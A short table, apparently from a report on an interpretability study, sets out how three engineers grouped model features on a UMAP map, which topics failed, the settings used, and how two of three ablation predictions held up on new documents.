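| Failures | Five topics produced no group that survived a check in the original space. One engineer mistook a gap on the page for a real distance. |
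| Who the experts were | Three engineers took part. None had helped to build the map, and each had an hour of training and no help afterwards. |
| Settings | They used UMAP with 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, after trying four other settings on a different layer. |
| What they tested afterwards | For each of the three remaining groups, they wrote down the expected effect of removing it, then compared the actual effect on new documents with that of removing random features. Two of the three predictions came true. |
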